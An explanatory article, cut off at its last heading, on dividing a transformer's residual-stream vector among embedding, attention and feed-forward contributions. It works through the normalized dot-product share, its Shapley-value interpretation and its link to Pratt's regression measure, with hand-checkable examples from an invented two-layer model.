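# Dot-product attribution of attention and feed-forward contributions at a token position in transformer language models

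## How a transformer builds the vector at one token position

A transformer language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To do this, it builds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text by addition. Attention blocks add vectors that carry information from other positions in the text. Feed-forward blocks add vectors that they compute from what has already accumulated at a single position. Dot-product attribution divides the resulting vector among the blocks that produced it. For example, it can be used to work out how much of the vector at the last word of a prompt came from attention blocks and how much came from feed-forward blocks.

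After the prompt "the keys to the cabinet", a sensible next word is "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To favor "are", a model has to move information from "keys" to the position of "cabinet". The numbers below come from an invented model with two layers and two-dimensional vectors, which is small enough for readers to check the sums by hand.

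### Tokens, embeddings and the running sum

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, here five, one per word. Each place in that sequence is a token position, and the model keeps a separate vector for it at every layer. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position, while others encode position only inside the attention blocks. In the invented model, "cabinet" has the embedding (1, −1). The second coordinate represents grammatical number and is negative for singular and positive for plural.

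Then come the layers. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, call each block a sub-layer and count two to a layer, attention first and feed-forward second. Each sub-layer computes a vector, and the model adds it to what is already at the position:

| Step at "cabinet" | Vector added | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Layer 1, attention | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |
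| Layer 1, feed-forward | (2, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Layer 2, attention | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Layer 2, feed-forward | (2, 1) | (4, 3) |

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the general rule as two equations. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $m_i^{l}$ for the vector halfway through the layer. Leaving normalization out for the moment,

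$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FF}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

The attention sub-layer takes in the vectors at position $i$ and every earlier position, while the feed-forward sub-layer takes in only the vector at position $i$. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the two updates into a single sum of the old vector, the attention output and the feed-forward output. This form is convenient, but the feed-forward output depends on the attention output.

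The running sum is called the residual stream. The picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic on reverse-engineering transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward sub-layers. Other researchers had mostly called these vectors embeddings, but Elhage and colleagues preferred to think of the stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The stream itself does no processing, and any later layer can use what an earlier one has added. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. In the table, the second attention sub-layer subtracts 1 from the 3 that had built up in the first coordinate.

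Real streams are much wider than two numbers and receive more additions. Elhage and colleagues give widths of hundreds of numbers for small models and tens of thousands for large ones. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts 2L sub-layers that add to the stream in a model with L layers, so GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 96 layers, makes 192 additions to the embedding.

### What attention heads and feed-forward sub-layers add

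An attention sub-layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head compares the vector at the current position with the vector at every position available to it, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each of those vectors by a matrix of its own and adds up the products in proportion to the weights. At position $i$, a head contributes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

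where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's matrix. The weights settle where information comes from. The matrix settles what the head does with it.

Suppose the first layer of the invented model has a single head, and at "cabinet" this head gives "keys" an attention weight of 0.75. The head's matrix turns the vector at "keys" into (0, 4) and the vectors at the other four positions into (0, 0). The head then adds 0.75 × (0, 4) = (0, 3) to the vector at "cabinet", which carries the plural from the second position to the fifth. The table lists (0, 3) as the attention entry for layer 1.

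With more than one head, the sub-layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. This sum is not visible in standard implementations, which join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting the matrix into one slice per head gives the same answer, so each head can be examined separately. Their small models typically had 12 heads, each working with 64 numbers, and a stream 768 numbers wide.

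The feed-forward sub-layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width:

$$\mathrm{FF}(m) = g(m W_{\mathrm{in}})\, W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

The numbers in the middle are the sub-layer's neurons, and a typical sub-layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that feed-forward sub-layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many large models now replace each feed-forward sub-layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the sub-layer still adds one vector per position. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 256 experts in such a sub-layer and uses nine at a time, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*.

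Only attention moves information between positions, but a feed-forward output can still depend on earlier words through what attention has already brought in. In the table, the first feed-forward sub-layer receives (1, 2), and the 2 is there because the attention head had just brought the plural over from "keys". A different second word would have given the sub-layer a different input and, in general, a different output. Attributing a vector to a feed-forward sub-layer therefore identifies where the vector was produced, but the sub-layer may have used information from anywhere earlier in the prompt to produce it.

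### Why the position matters

The word "the" occurs twice in the prompt, at positions 1 and 4. If the model adds no position vector at the start, both positions start with the same embedding. The first attention sub-layer then makes the two vectors different. At position 1 the head can attend only to "the" itself, which its matrix turns into (0, 0), so it adds nothing. At position 4 it can also attend to "keys", and if it gives that position half its attention weight, it adds (0, 2). The feed-forward sub-layer applies the same weights at both positions, but its inputs now differ, so the two vectors continue to diverge.

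A sub-layer outputs a separate vector at each position of each prompt, so a statement such as "attention contributes a third" has to refer to one position or to an average over many. For next-token prediction, the usual choice is the last position, because the model computes the next token's scores from the vector there.

### Normalization before or after

The running sum can become very large or very small, which makes training unstable, so transformers rescale vectors by their size. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, now the usual choice, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The root mean square equals the vector's length up to a constant factor, which the gains can absorb, so the invented model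 can just divide by length.

Where the model does this matters a good deal for attribution. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, set the two arrangements out in one line each. With $N$ for normalization and $F$ for either kind of sub-layer, they are

$$\text{before:}\quad x_{\mathrm{new}} = x + F(N(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{after:}\quad x_{\mathrm{new}} = N(x + F(x))$$

When normalization comes before a sub-layer, the sub-layer works on a rescaled copy and the stream is unchanged. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing transformer, contrasts this with normalization after the sub-layer, which changes everything accumulated in the stream so far. For example, the sum (1, 2) in the second row of the table has length 2.24, so normalizing it gives (0.45, 0.89). This shrinks the embedding's part from (1, −1) to (0.45, −0.45) and the attention part from (0,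 3) to (0, 1.34). By the end of the second layer, the embedding has been rescaled four times and the last feed-forward output once.

The original 2017 transformer normalized after each sub-layer, as did BERT, the 2018 Google model that Mickus and colleagues analyzed. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and its heads draw on positions to both the left and the right. GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA all normalize before each sub-layer, and Chen and Wei, who favor normalizing after, acknowledge that modern language models overwhelmingly normalize before. Some models use in-between designs. Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of a sub-layer. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the output according to Raschka, although *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) groups it with the Gemma models. Both designs normalize the output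 before adding it to the stream, so the stream is still a plain sum, but of rescaled outputs.

Some large models from 2026 do not use a plain sum. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that adding every output with a weight of exactly 1 makes the vector grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. They instead let each layer draw on earlier outputs with learned weights that depend on the input. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, uses this method (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel streams at each position and mixes them at every layer. Each layer takes a weighted combination of the streams as its input and distributes its output across all of them. GLM-5.3-Flash has four such streams (Raschka, *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*). According to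 *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to these models. The equations above describe the standard design, on which most of the attribution literature is based.

### Dot products, logits and the two references

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so (a, b) · (c, d) = ac + bd. It also has a geometric meaning:

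$$u \cdot v = \lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here the double bars denote length and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Dividing the dot product by the length of $v$ gives the projection of $u$ on $v$, which is how far $u$ extends in the direction of $v$. The dot product is positive when $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more. At 90 degrees it is zero, however long the vectors are.

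The final vector at "cabinet" is (4, 3), with length 5. The two attention outputs add up to (−1, 4) and the two feed-forward outputs to (4, 0). The attention total is slightly longer, 4.1 against 4, but its dot product with the final vector is 8, while that of the feed-forward total is 16. This is because the feed-forward total is about 37 degrees away from the final vector and the attention total about 67. The second attention output alone, (−1, 1), points slightly away from the final vector, so its dot product is −1.

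The model itself uses dot products to score candidates for the next token. It normalizes the final vector one last time, which turns (4, 3) into (0.8, 0.6), and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product with a token's vector is that token's logit, or raw score. If "are" has the vector (1, 1) and "is" has the vector (1, −1), their logits are 1.4 and 0.2. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If these two words were the whole vocabulary, "are" would get a probability of 77 percent.

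If the model computed its logits from the embedding alone, the vector (1, −1), once rescaled, would give "is" a logit of 1.4 and "are" a logit of 0. Elhage and colleagues found that, in general, the direct path from embedding to logits can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack".

A token's unembedding vector is an output direction, and so is the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors. The vector for "are" minus the vector for "is" equals (0, 2). The dot product with this direction is 8 for the attention total, −2 for the embedding, and 0 for the feed-forward total. In this invented example, the feed-forward sub-layers therefore contribute most to the final vector's direction but nothing to the choice between the two verbs.

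The reference for a score of this kind can be the whole vector at the position, as in the normalized dot product of Mickus and colleagues, or an output direction, as in direct logit attribution.

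## Writing that vector as a sum of sub-layer outputs

Both kinds of score start from the same list of vectors, called terms, that add up to the vector at one position. How hard it is to write this list depends on where the model normalizes.

### Models that normalize before each sub-layer

In these models the list is the record of additions. Write $a^l$ for the vector that layer $l$'s attention sub-layer outputs at the position in a given run, and $f^l$ for the feed-forward output. Layer 1 turns the embedding $x^0$ into $x^0 + a^1 + f^1$, layer 2 adds $a^2 + f^2$ to that, and after $L$ layers the stream holds

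$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + f^l\right)$$

Later layers add to this sum but do not rescale what is already in it.

Only the final normalization stands between this sum and the logits. RMSNorm's division by a single number $s$ and its multiplication by the gains $g$ both distribute over addition. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

$$N(x^L) = \frac{g}{s} \odot x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\frac{g}{s} \odot a^l + \frac{g}{s} \odot f^l\right)$$

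*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) also multiplies each scaled term by the unembedding matrix, which expresses the logits as a sum with one part per term. In the invented model, the gains are 1 and $s$ is 5. After scaling, the embedding is (0.2, −0.2), the attention total is (−0.2, 0.8) and the feed-forward total is (0.8, 0). They sum to the normalized vector (0.8, 0.6).

An analyst can check the sum by recording sub-layer outputs from a real model. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of 14 small language models from six families, compared the sum of each layer's two outputs with the change in the stream across that layer. The median relative error in its runs was between 0.65 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, about the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. At lower precision the check fails even when the outputs are right, because subtracting two large, nearly equal vectors loses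 most of the accurate digits.

The same check can show that the analyst is reading the outputs at the wrong point. Gemma-2 applies an extra normalization to each output before adding it to the stream. Vectors read before this step differed from the real change by a median relative error of 0.94, while vectors read after it matched to 8 × 10⁻⁸. Component names in the code are not a reliable guide to where to read, because "post_attention_layernorm" normalizes the attention output in Gemma-2 but the input to the feed-forward sub-layer in Llama and Qwen. The sum also holds when a sub-layer routes tokens to experts. In two Granite models that do this, it matched to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ once the check included the constant by which these models multiply every output.

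### Models that normalize after each sub-layer

In BERT, each output passes through its own sub-layer's normalization and every later one. Number the sub-layers from 1 to $\Lambda = 2L$, so that layer $l$'s attention sub-layer is number $2l-1$ and its feed-forward sub-layer is number $2l$. Mickus and colleagues start from what sub-layer $\lambda$ does to its input $x$:

$$y = g_\lambda \odot \frac{S_\lambda(x) + x - m_\lambda \mathbf{1}}{s_\lambda} + b_\lambda$$

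Here $S_\lambda(x)$ is the sub-layer's output, $m_\lambda$ and $s_\lambda$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $S_\lambda(x) + x$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $b_\lambda$ is LayerNorm's learned bias. Splitting the fraction gives the new output, the old vector and the subtracted mean, each multiplied by $g_\lambda / s_\lambda$, plus the bias. The next sub-layer multiplies all of these by $g_{\lambda+1} / s_{\lambda+1}$ and adds its own output, mean and bias terms, and each later sub-layer does the same.

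Suppose layer 1 of the invented model normalized this way, by length alone, and its sub-layers still output (0, 3) and (2, −1). The attention step again leaves (0.45, 0.89), after division by √5. Adding the feed-forward output gives (2.45, −0.11), of length √6. The layer's final vector then splits as follows:

| Term | Original vector | Divided by | Part of the final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1) | √5 × √6 ≈ 5.48 | (0.18, −0.18) |
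| Attention | (0, 3) | √5 × √6 ≈ 5.48 | (0, 0.55) |
| Feed-forward | (2, −1) | √6 ≈ 2.45 | (0.82, −0.41) |
| Sum | | | (1.00, −0.04) |

For a full model it helps to have one symbol for everything that happens to a vector from normalization $\lambda$ onward:

$$G_\lambda = \frac{g_\lambda \odot g_{\lambda+1} \odot \cdots \odot g_\Lambda}{s_\lambda \, s_{\lambda+1} \cdots s_\Lambda}$$

Past the last normalization nothing more happens, so $G_{\Lambda+1}$ is a vector of ones. The final vector $e$ at the position is then the sum of four terms, $e = i + h + f + c$, where

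$$i = G_1 \odot x_0 \qquad h = \sum_{l=1}^{L} G_{2l-1} \odot \tilde h_l \qquad f = \sum_{l=1}^{L} G_{2l} \odot \tilde f_l$$

$$c = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{\Lambda} \left(G_{\lambda+1} \odot b_\lambda - m_\lambda G_\lambda\right) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(G_{2l-1} \odot b_l^{\mathrm{att}} + G_{2l} \odot b_l^{\mathrm{ff}}\right)$$

The input term $i$ is the rescaled embedding, which in BERT includes the position and segment vectors. The attention term $h$ and the feed-forward term $f$ collect the outputs of their sub-layers, with tildes marking that the output biases have been removed. BERT also normalizes the embedding before the first sub-layer, which multiplies $i$ by one more factor and adds one more mean term and bias term to $c$.

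### What ends up in c

The term $c$ includes whatever the model adds without computing it from a particular token: LayerNorm's biases, the means that LayerNorm subtracts, the output biases of the attention and feed-forward sub-layers, and the biases in the attention heads' value vectors. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a bias added to every value vector appears unchanged in their weighted sum, whatever the individual weights are.

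Some biases cannot go into $c$. The feed-forward sub-layer adds a bias before its non-linear function, and this bias cannot be separated from the function's output, so it stays inside $f$. An attention head compares query and key vectors to set its weights, and the biases on those vectors affect only the weights.

Mickus and colleagues describe $c$ as a side effect of the architecture and did not expect it to carry meaning, but it turned out to be a sizeable part of BERT's vectors. The biases and gains are the same for every input, but the means and scales vary, so $c$ is a weighted sum of fixed vectors whose weights change from token to token. Two fixed vectors per normalization are enough, so BERT's base version, with 24 sub-layers and an extra normalization at the start, needs only 50 vectors in a space of 768 dimensions.

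Adding the four terms back together reproduced BERT's actual vectors to within 10⁻⁷ in every component.

### Exact for one recorded run

The factors in these formulas are computed during the run. In the invented model, the final scale is 5 because the embedding and the four sub-layer outputs add up to (4, 3). If the feed-forward outputs were missing and everything else stayed the same, the sum would be (0, 3) and the scale would be 3. The embedding's part would grow from (0.2, −0.2) to (0.33, −0.33), although the embedding had not changed. To split the vector, an analyst records the scale of 5 and treats it as a constant, called a frozen scale.

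The scale is the only part of LayerNorm that needs this treatment. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation that removes one direction from the vector, and that the gain and bias are also fixed. The remaining step divides by a number that changes with the input, which they describe as a variable reweighting of everything that passes through the normalization.

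The decomposition also treats attention weights as fixed, even though they depend on the input. For example, the head that brings the plural to "cabinet" gives "keys" a weight of 0.75 because of the vectors at those two positions, but the decomposition uses 0.75 as a constant. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing computations in image-generating transformers, builds a substitute model that stores LayerNorm's denominators and the attention weights from one run. Mean subtraction and the vectors that attention carries can still vary with the input. Stored corrections make each substitute attention sub-layer match the original on the recorded input, but the stored numbers would generally be wrong for any other input.

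Splitting a normalized vector into parts exactly describes a vector the model has already computed, but only approximates what each part would have produced alone. This explains why some researchers call the split exact and others call it approximate. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of BERT's attention step, including normalization, into parts from different tokens and call the result free of approximation. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) splits a normalized input into a token part and a position part and calls the split approximate, because both parts affect the standard deviation that divides them.

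Newer designs add to the list of things to record. In DeepSeek-V4, layer $l$ updates the matrix of parallel streams $X_l$ by the rule

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Here $A_l$ forms the layer's input, $C_l$ distributes its output, and $B_l$ mixes the existing streams. Unrolling this rule gives a sum again, in which each layer's output appears multiplied by its own $C_l$ and then by every later $B$, much as a BERT output picks up every later gain and scale. The model computes parts of all three matrices from the streams themselves, so the sum holds only with the matrices from that run. The experiments in *Ablate and Rescue*, on a 781-million-parameter model of this design, likewise recorded the mixing matrices and froze them before zeroing any stream.

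### Why the terms are not independent

Mickus and colleagues state that their equation does not make the terms independent of one another or fully disentangle the model's computations. Shared scales link the terms, and feed-forward outputs depend on what attention has already brought in, so a change in $h$ generally changes $f$. Once the scales, means and attention weights are fixed, the feed-forward term is the only one of the four that is not a linear combination of vectors. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses with a single number, concludes that a component's part in the sum differs from the effect of removing that component.

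Mickus and colleagues argue that it seems reasonable to describe each layer by what it adds, because in earlier work transformers tolerated some reordering of their layers and researchers inserted new computation between existing sub-layers. That is a fair reason to expect the decomposition to be useful. But tolerance of reordering is a matter of degree, and it does not show that any particular output would have been the same without the ones before it.

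A sub-layer's position also affects how large its term can be. Within a BERT layer, the attention output goes through one more normalization than the feed-forward output. In a 12-layer BERT, the first layer's attention output goes through 24 normalizations and its feed-forward output through 23, while the counts for the last layer are 2 and 1. In the worked example, the attention output starts out longer than the feed-forward output (3 against 2.24) but ends up shorter (0.55 against 0.91). Mickus and colleagues think the extra normalization probably accounts for part of the difference in size between $f$ and $h$. A large gain or a scale below 1 can make that normalization lengthen a vector instead of shrinking it.

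The decomposition is still correct, because the model does rescale the attention output twice and the final vector contains the smaller version. But a small attention term in BERT can reflect the order of the sub-layers as well as what attention computed. Models that normalize before each sub-layer avoid this problem in the final vector, because all its terms share one scale.

### Choices left to the analyst

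The sums over layers in $h$ and $f$ are a convenience. GPT-3 has 193 separate terms, one for the embedding and one for each sub-layer, and an analyst can add them up by layer, by type or not at all. Totals are easier to read but hide sub-layer contributions that offset each other.

Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, tested how much the grouping matters in translation models. The decoders of these models have two attention sub-layers per layer, one for the source sentence and one for the translation so far, so grouping by sub-layer gives five terms instead of four. Mickus and Vázquez compared this with a grouping by origin, which uses a linear approximation to attribute each feed-forward output to the source sentence, the translation so far or the biases. For six models, they measured how closely changes in a term's angle to the whole vector tracked changes in translation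 quality.

Both groupings have a term that seems to represent the influence of the translation so far, but a result about one term does not carry over to the other. One Russian-to-English model had the second-highest correlation of the six models for the sub-layer grouping's term and the lowest for the term in the grouping by origin. A model trained on Indo-European languages had a very low correlation under the sub-layer grouping and the second-highest under the grouping by origin.

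**Biases and means.** Mickus and colleagues leave the subtracted mean in $c$. Kobayashi and colleagues instead subtract from each term its own mean, which gives the same total because the terms' means add up to the mean of the whole. If the invented model used LayerNorm at the end, it would subtract 3.5 from both entries of (4, 3), leaving (0.5, −0.5) before any scaling:

| Treatment of the mean | Embedding | Attention | Feed-forward | c |
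|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in c | (1, −1) | (−1, 4) | (4, 0) | (−3.5, −3.5) |
| Taken out of each term | (1, −1) | (−2.5, 2.5) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

The length of the feed-forward term falls from 4 to 2.83, but its dot product with the total is 2 in both rows. The entries of the total add up to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry of the term does not change the dot product. With learned gains and biases, the two dot products are generally no longer equal, so in BERT how the mean is handled can change the scores as well as the lengths.

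There are more options for the learned biases. Kobayashi and colleagues left LayerNorm's bias out of their measurements because it belongs neither to the token nor to its context. *DecompX* (2023), a method that divides BERT-style vectors among input tokens, spreads each bias over the terms in proportion to the absolute value of each term's dot product with it. Most of the bias therefore goes to long terms that point along or against it. This leaves no unexplained remainder, but the rule is a convention that the model's arithmetic does not determine. In a model with RMSNorm and no biases, $c$ is zero, so no rule is needed.

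The formulas work at any depth if the sums include only the terms up to that depth. After layer 1 of the invented model, for example, the vector (3, 1) is a sum of three terms. Later layers add more terms, and in BERT they also rescale the earlier ones. With attention residuals, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* describes, each sub-layer takes its own weighted mix of the earlier outputs as input, so the analyst has to specify which sub-layer's input to split.

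Taking the direction from a point half a layer earlier can reverse the sign of a sub-layer's measured contribution. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* looked for a direction in the stream that separates true statements from false ones, and measured how far each sub-layer's output differed along it between the two groups. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the feed-forward output pointed toward the true side by 0.54 standard deviations when the direction was taken just after that output joined the stream, so the output had helped to set the direction used to measure it. When the direction was taken just before the output joined, the same output pointed toward the false side by 1.17 standard deviations.

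## Scoring each term against the whole vector

Each term in the sum is itself a long list of numbers, so an analyst who wants to compare terms has to turn each one into a single score. Mickus and colleagues wanted a score that depends on whether the term points in the same direction as the whole vector, and on how large it is relative to that vector. For a term $t$ and a whole vector $e$, they chose

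$$\mathrm{share}(t) = \frac{t \cdot e}{e \cdot e}$$

The denominator is the squared length of $e$.

Suppose the vector at some position is the sum of an embedding term $i$ = (1, 0), an attention term $h$ = (3, 1) and a feed-forward term $f$ = (−1, 3), with no biases. The whole vector is $e$ = (3, 4), and its squared length is 25.

| Term | Vector | Length | Dot product with e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
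| Embedding, i | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Attention, h | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 13 | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward, f | (−1, 3) | 3.16 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Whole vector, e | (3, 4) | 5 | 25 | 1.00 |

The shares sum to 1 for any list of terms, because the dot product distributes over addition:

$$\sum_t \frac{t \cdot e}{e \cdot e} = \frac{\left(\sum_t t\right) \cdot e}{e \cdot e} = \frac{e \cdot e}{e \cdot e} = 1$$

The dot product distributes over addition, so the share of a group of terms is the sum of its members' shares. An analyst can compute one share per sub-layer, then add the shares by layer or by sub-layer type.

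Although $h$ and $f$ are equally long, $h$ has the larger share. Replacing the dot product with its geometric form, $\lVert t \rVert \lVert e \rVert \cos\theta$, explains the difference:

$$\mathrm{share}(t) = \frac{\lVert t \rVert}{\lVert e \rVert} \cos\theta$$

A term's share is its length divided by the length of $e$, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The length ratio is 0.63 for both $h$ and $f$, but $h$ is 35 degrees from $e$ and $f$ is 55 degrees from it. The cosines are 0.82 and 0.57, so the shares are 0.52 for $h$ and 0.36 for $f$.

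Any term also splits into a part along $e$, equal to its share times $e$, and a part perpendicular to $e$. The lengths of these two parts are 2.6 and 1.8 for $h$, 1.8 and 2.6 for $f$, and 0.6 and 0.8 for the embedding. The three lengths along $e$ add up to 5, the length of $e$, and the perpendicular parts cancel, as they must for any list of terms that sums to $e$. The share depends only on the part along $e$, so the perpendicular part of $f$ has no effect on its score, even though it is the longer of the two.

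### Shares that are negative, zero or above 1

A term's share can be negative or greater than 1. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) apply the same ratio to source tokens inside an attention sub-layer. They interpret it as a signed fraction of the output, where a vector with a positive value reinforces the output's direction and one with a negative value opposes it.

If one term's share is above 1, the other terms' shares must add up to a negative number. For example, if two sub-layers output (6, 8) and (−3, −4), the sum is again (3, 4), and the shares are 2 and −1. The second output cancels half of the first.

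A term with a share of zero can still affect the vector's direction and length. Suppose $e$ = (3, 4) is the sum of (4, −3) and (−1, 7). The first term is at right angles to $e$, so its share is 0 and the other term's share is 1, but the first term is as long as $e$. Without it, the vector would be (−1, 7), which is 45 degrees away from $e$ and 41 percent longer.

### Dividing up the squared length

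Multiplying a term's share by $e \cdot e$ gives the dot product $t \cdot e$, and these dot products sum to the squared length of the whole vector $e$. For the three terms above, they are 3, 13 and 9, which sum to 25. A term's share is therefore the fraction of the squared length that it contributes.

There are two obvious ways to measure that part. One is to remove the term from the finished sum and see how much the squared length falls, leaving the other terms as they were:

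$$e \cdot e - (e - t) \cdot (e - t) = 2\,t \cdot e - t \cdot t$$

Removing $h$ leaves (0, 3), so the squared length falls by 16, from 25 to 9. The other way to measure a term's contribution is to take the squared length of the term alone, $t \cdot t$, which is 10 for $h$. The average of 16 and 10 is 13, which is the dot product of $h$ with $e$. For any term $t$, removing it lowers the squared length by $2\,t \cdot e - t \cdot t$, and the average of this and $t \cdot t$ is $t \cdot e$.

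The two measurements differ because the terms overlap. The dot product of $h$ and $i$ is 3, and it appears twice in the squared length of the sum, as $h \cdot i$ and as $i \cdot h$. Removing $h$ removes both copies, while the squared length of $h$ alone includes neither. The share assigns one copy to each term, so the share of $h$ is 10 + 3 = 13. The embedding's share is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the sum of its own squared length, its dot product with $h$, and its dot product with $f$. The terms $h$ and $f$ are at right angles, so they have no overlap to split.

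Splitting every overlap equally is also the result of a standard rule in game theory, the Shapley value. The rule divides a joint result among several contributors. It adds the contributors one at a time in every possible order, records how much each addition changes the result, and averages over the orders. With three terms there are six orders:

| Order of adding | Change from i | Change from h | Change from f |
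|---|---|---|---|
| i, h, f | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| i, f, h | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| h, i, f | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| h, f, i | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| f, i, h | −1 | 16 | 10 |
| f, h, i | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 3 | 13 | 9 |

The proof for any number of terms is short. When $t$ joins a set $J$ of terms already added, the squared length changes by

$$t \cdot t + 2 \sum_{u \in J} t \cdot u$$

Any other term $u$ comes before $t$ in half of all orders, so each $2\,t \cdot u$ contributes $t \cdot u$ on average. The average total is therefore $t \cdot t$ plus the sum of $t \cdot u$ over all the other terms, which equals $t \cdot e$.

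*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves the same result for the variance of a portfolio. An asset's Shapley value is the covariance of its return with the return of the whole portfolio. Covariance obeys the same algebra as the dot product, so the proof carries over line by line. A negative value means that the asset moves against the rest of the portfolio, which hedges it and lowers its variance.

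The Shapley value is a strong justification because it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must sum to the total. Contributors that always make the same difference must get equal shares, and a contributor that never makes a difference must get nothing. If the total is a weighted sum of two results, each contributor's share must be the same weighted sum of its shares of those results.

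These conditions apply once someone has chosen the quantity to divide. Squared length is more convenient to divide than length because merging other terms never changes a term's score. When length is divided instead, the embedding's Shapley value in the example is 0.64 if $h$ and $f$ are separate terms but 0.76 if an analyst merges them first. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give a similar example for standard deviation, which is to variance what length is to squared length.

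The shares divide the final vector's squared length exactly, which is convenient, but the model doesn't use that length to choose a token. RMSNorm divides it out, so doubling the final vector would leave every logit the same. The averaging over orders also works with recorded vectors, and it includes the case where the model adds $f$ without $h$, although $f$ depends on $h$ in a real run.

### Pratt's measure in regression

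Statisticians have argued for decades about the same ratio under another name. A linear regression predicts an outcome $y$ by adding up several variables $x_j$, each multiplied by a coefficient $b_j$. One way to rank the variables, which Hoffman proposed and Pratt later defended, multiplies each variable's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. With $s_j$ and $s_y$ for the standard deviations and $r_j$ for the correlation, this product simplifies to

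$$b_j \frac{s_j}{s_y} \, r_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_j x_j,\, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Pratt's measure is the share of the term $b_j x_j$ in the regression outcome $y$, with covariance in place of the dot product. The measures sum to R², the fraction of the variance in $y$ that the regression explains. A transformer's terms sum exactly to the vector, so their shares sum to 1.

*Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviews the objections to Pratt's measure. The measure can be negative, but people who divide up explained variance expect each part to be zero or more. Many statisticians, including Grömping, reject it for this reason. It can also be zero for a variable whose coefficient is not zero. According to Grömping, even its current advocates treat negative values as abnormal and advise against ranking variables before finding the cause.

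Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo (1998) defended Pratt's measure in *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression*. They examined a result that the statistician Bring had called counterintuitive and concluded that it was a defensible property of an importance measure. *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, 2018), a reply to Grömping, argues that, of the measures Grömping reviewed, only Pratt's has both a theoretically grounded definition of importance and a simple method of estimation.

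The objection to negative values is weaker for transformers. A negative share means that one recorded vector points away from the sum of all of them, which happens whenever a sub-layer partly removes what earlier ones wrote. Calling the share "importance" is a problem, though, because a sub-layer that removes information may be essential to the output. The objection about zeros still applies fully, as (4, −3) showed.

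In Pratt's measure, replacing a group of variables with other combinations of the same variables does not change the group's total. Grömping finds this property unconvincing for regression, but it is useful here because the attention term's share stays the same however an analyst divides the term into smaller vectors.

Regression also has a measure called LMG, which is never negative. It averages the rise in R² from adding a variable over all orders in which the variables can be added. Unlike Pratt's measure, LMG refits the coefficients for every set of variables. In a transformer, the terms are fixed vectors with no coefficients to fit, so averaging over orders gives Pratt's measure.

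### Changing the scale of a coordinate

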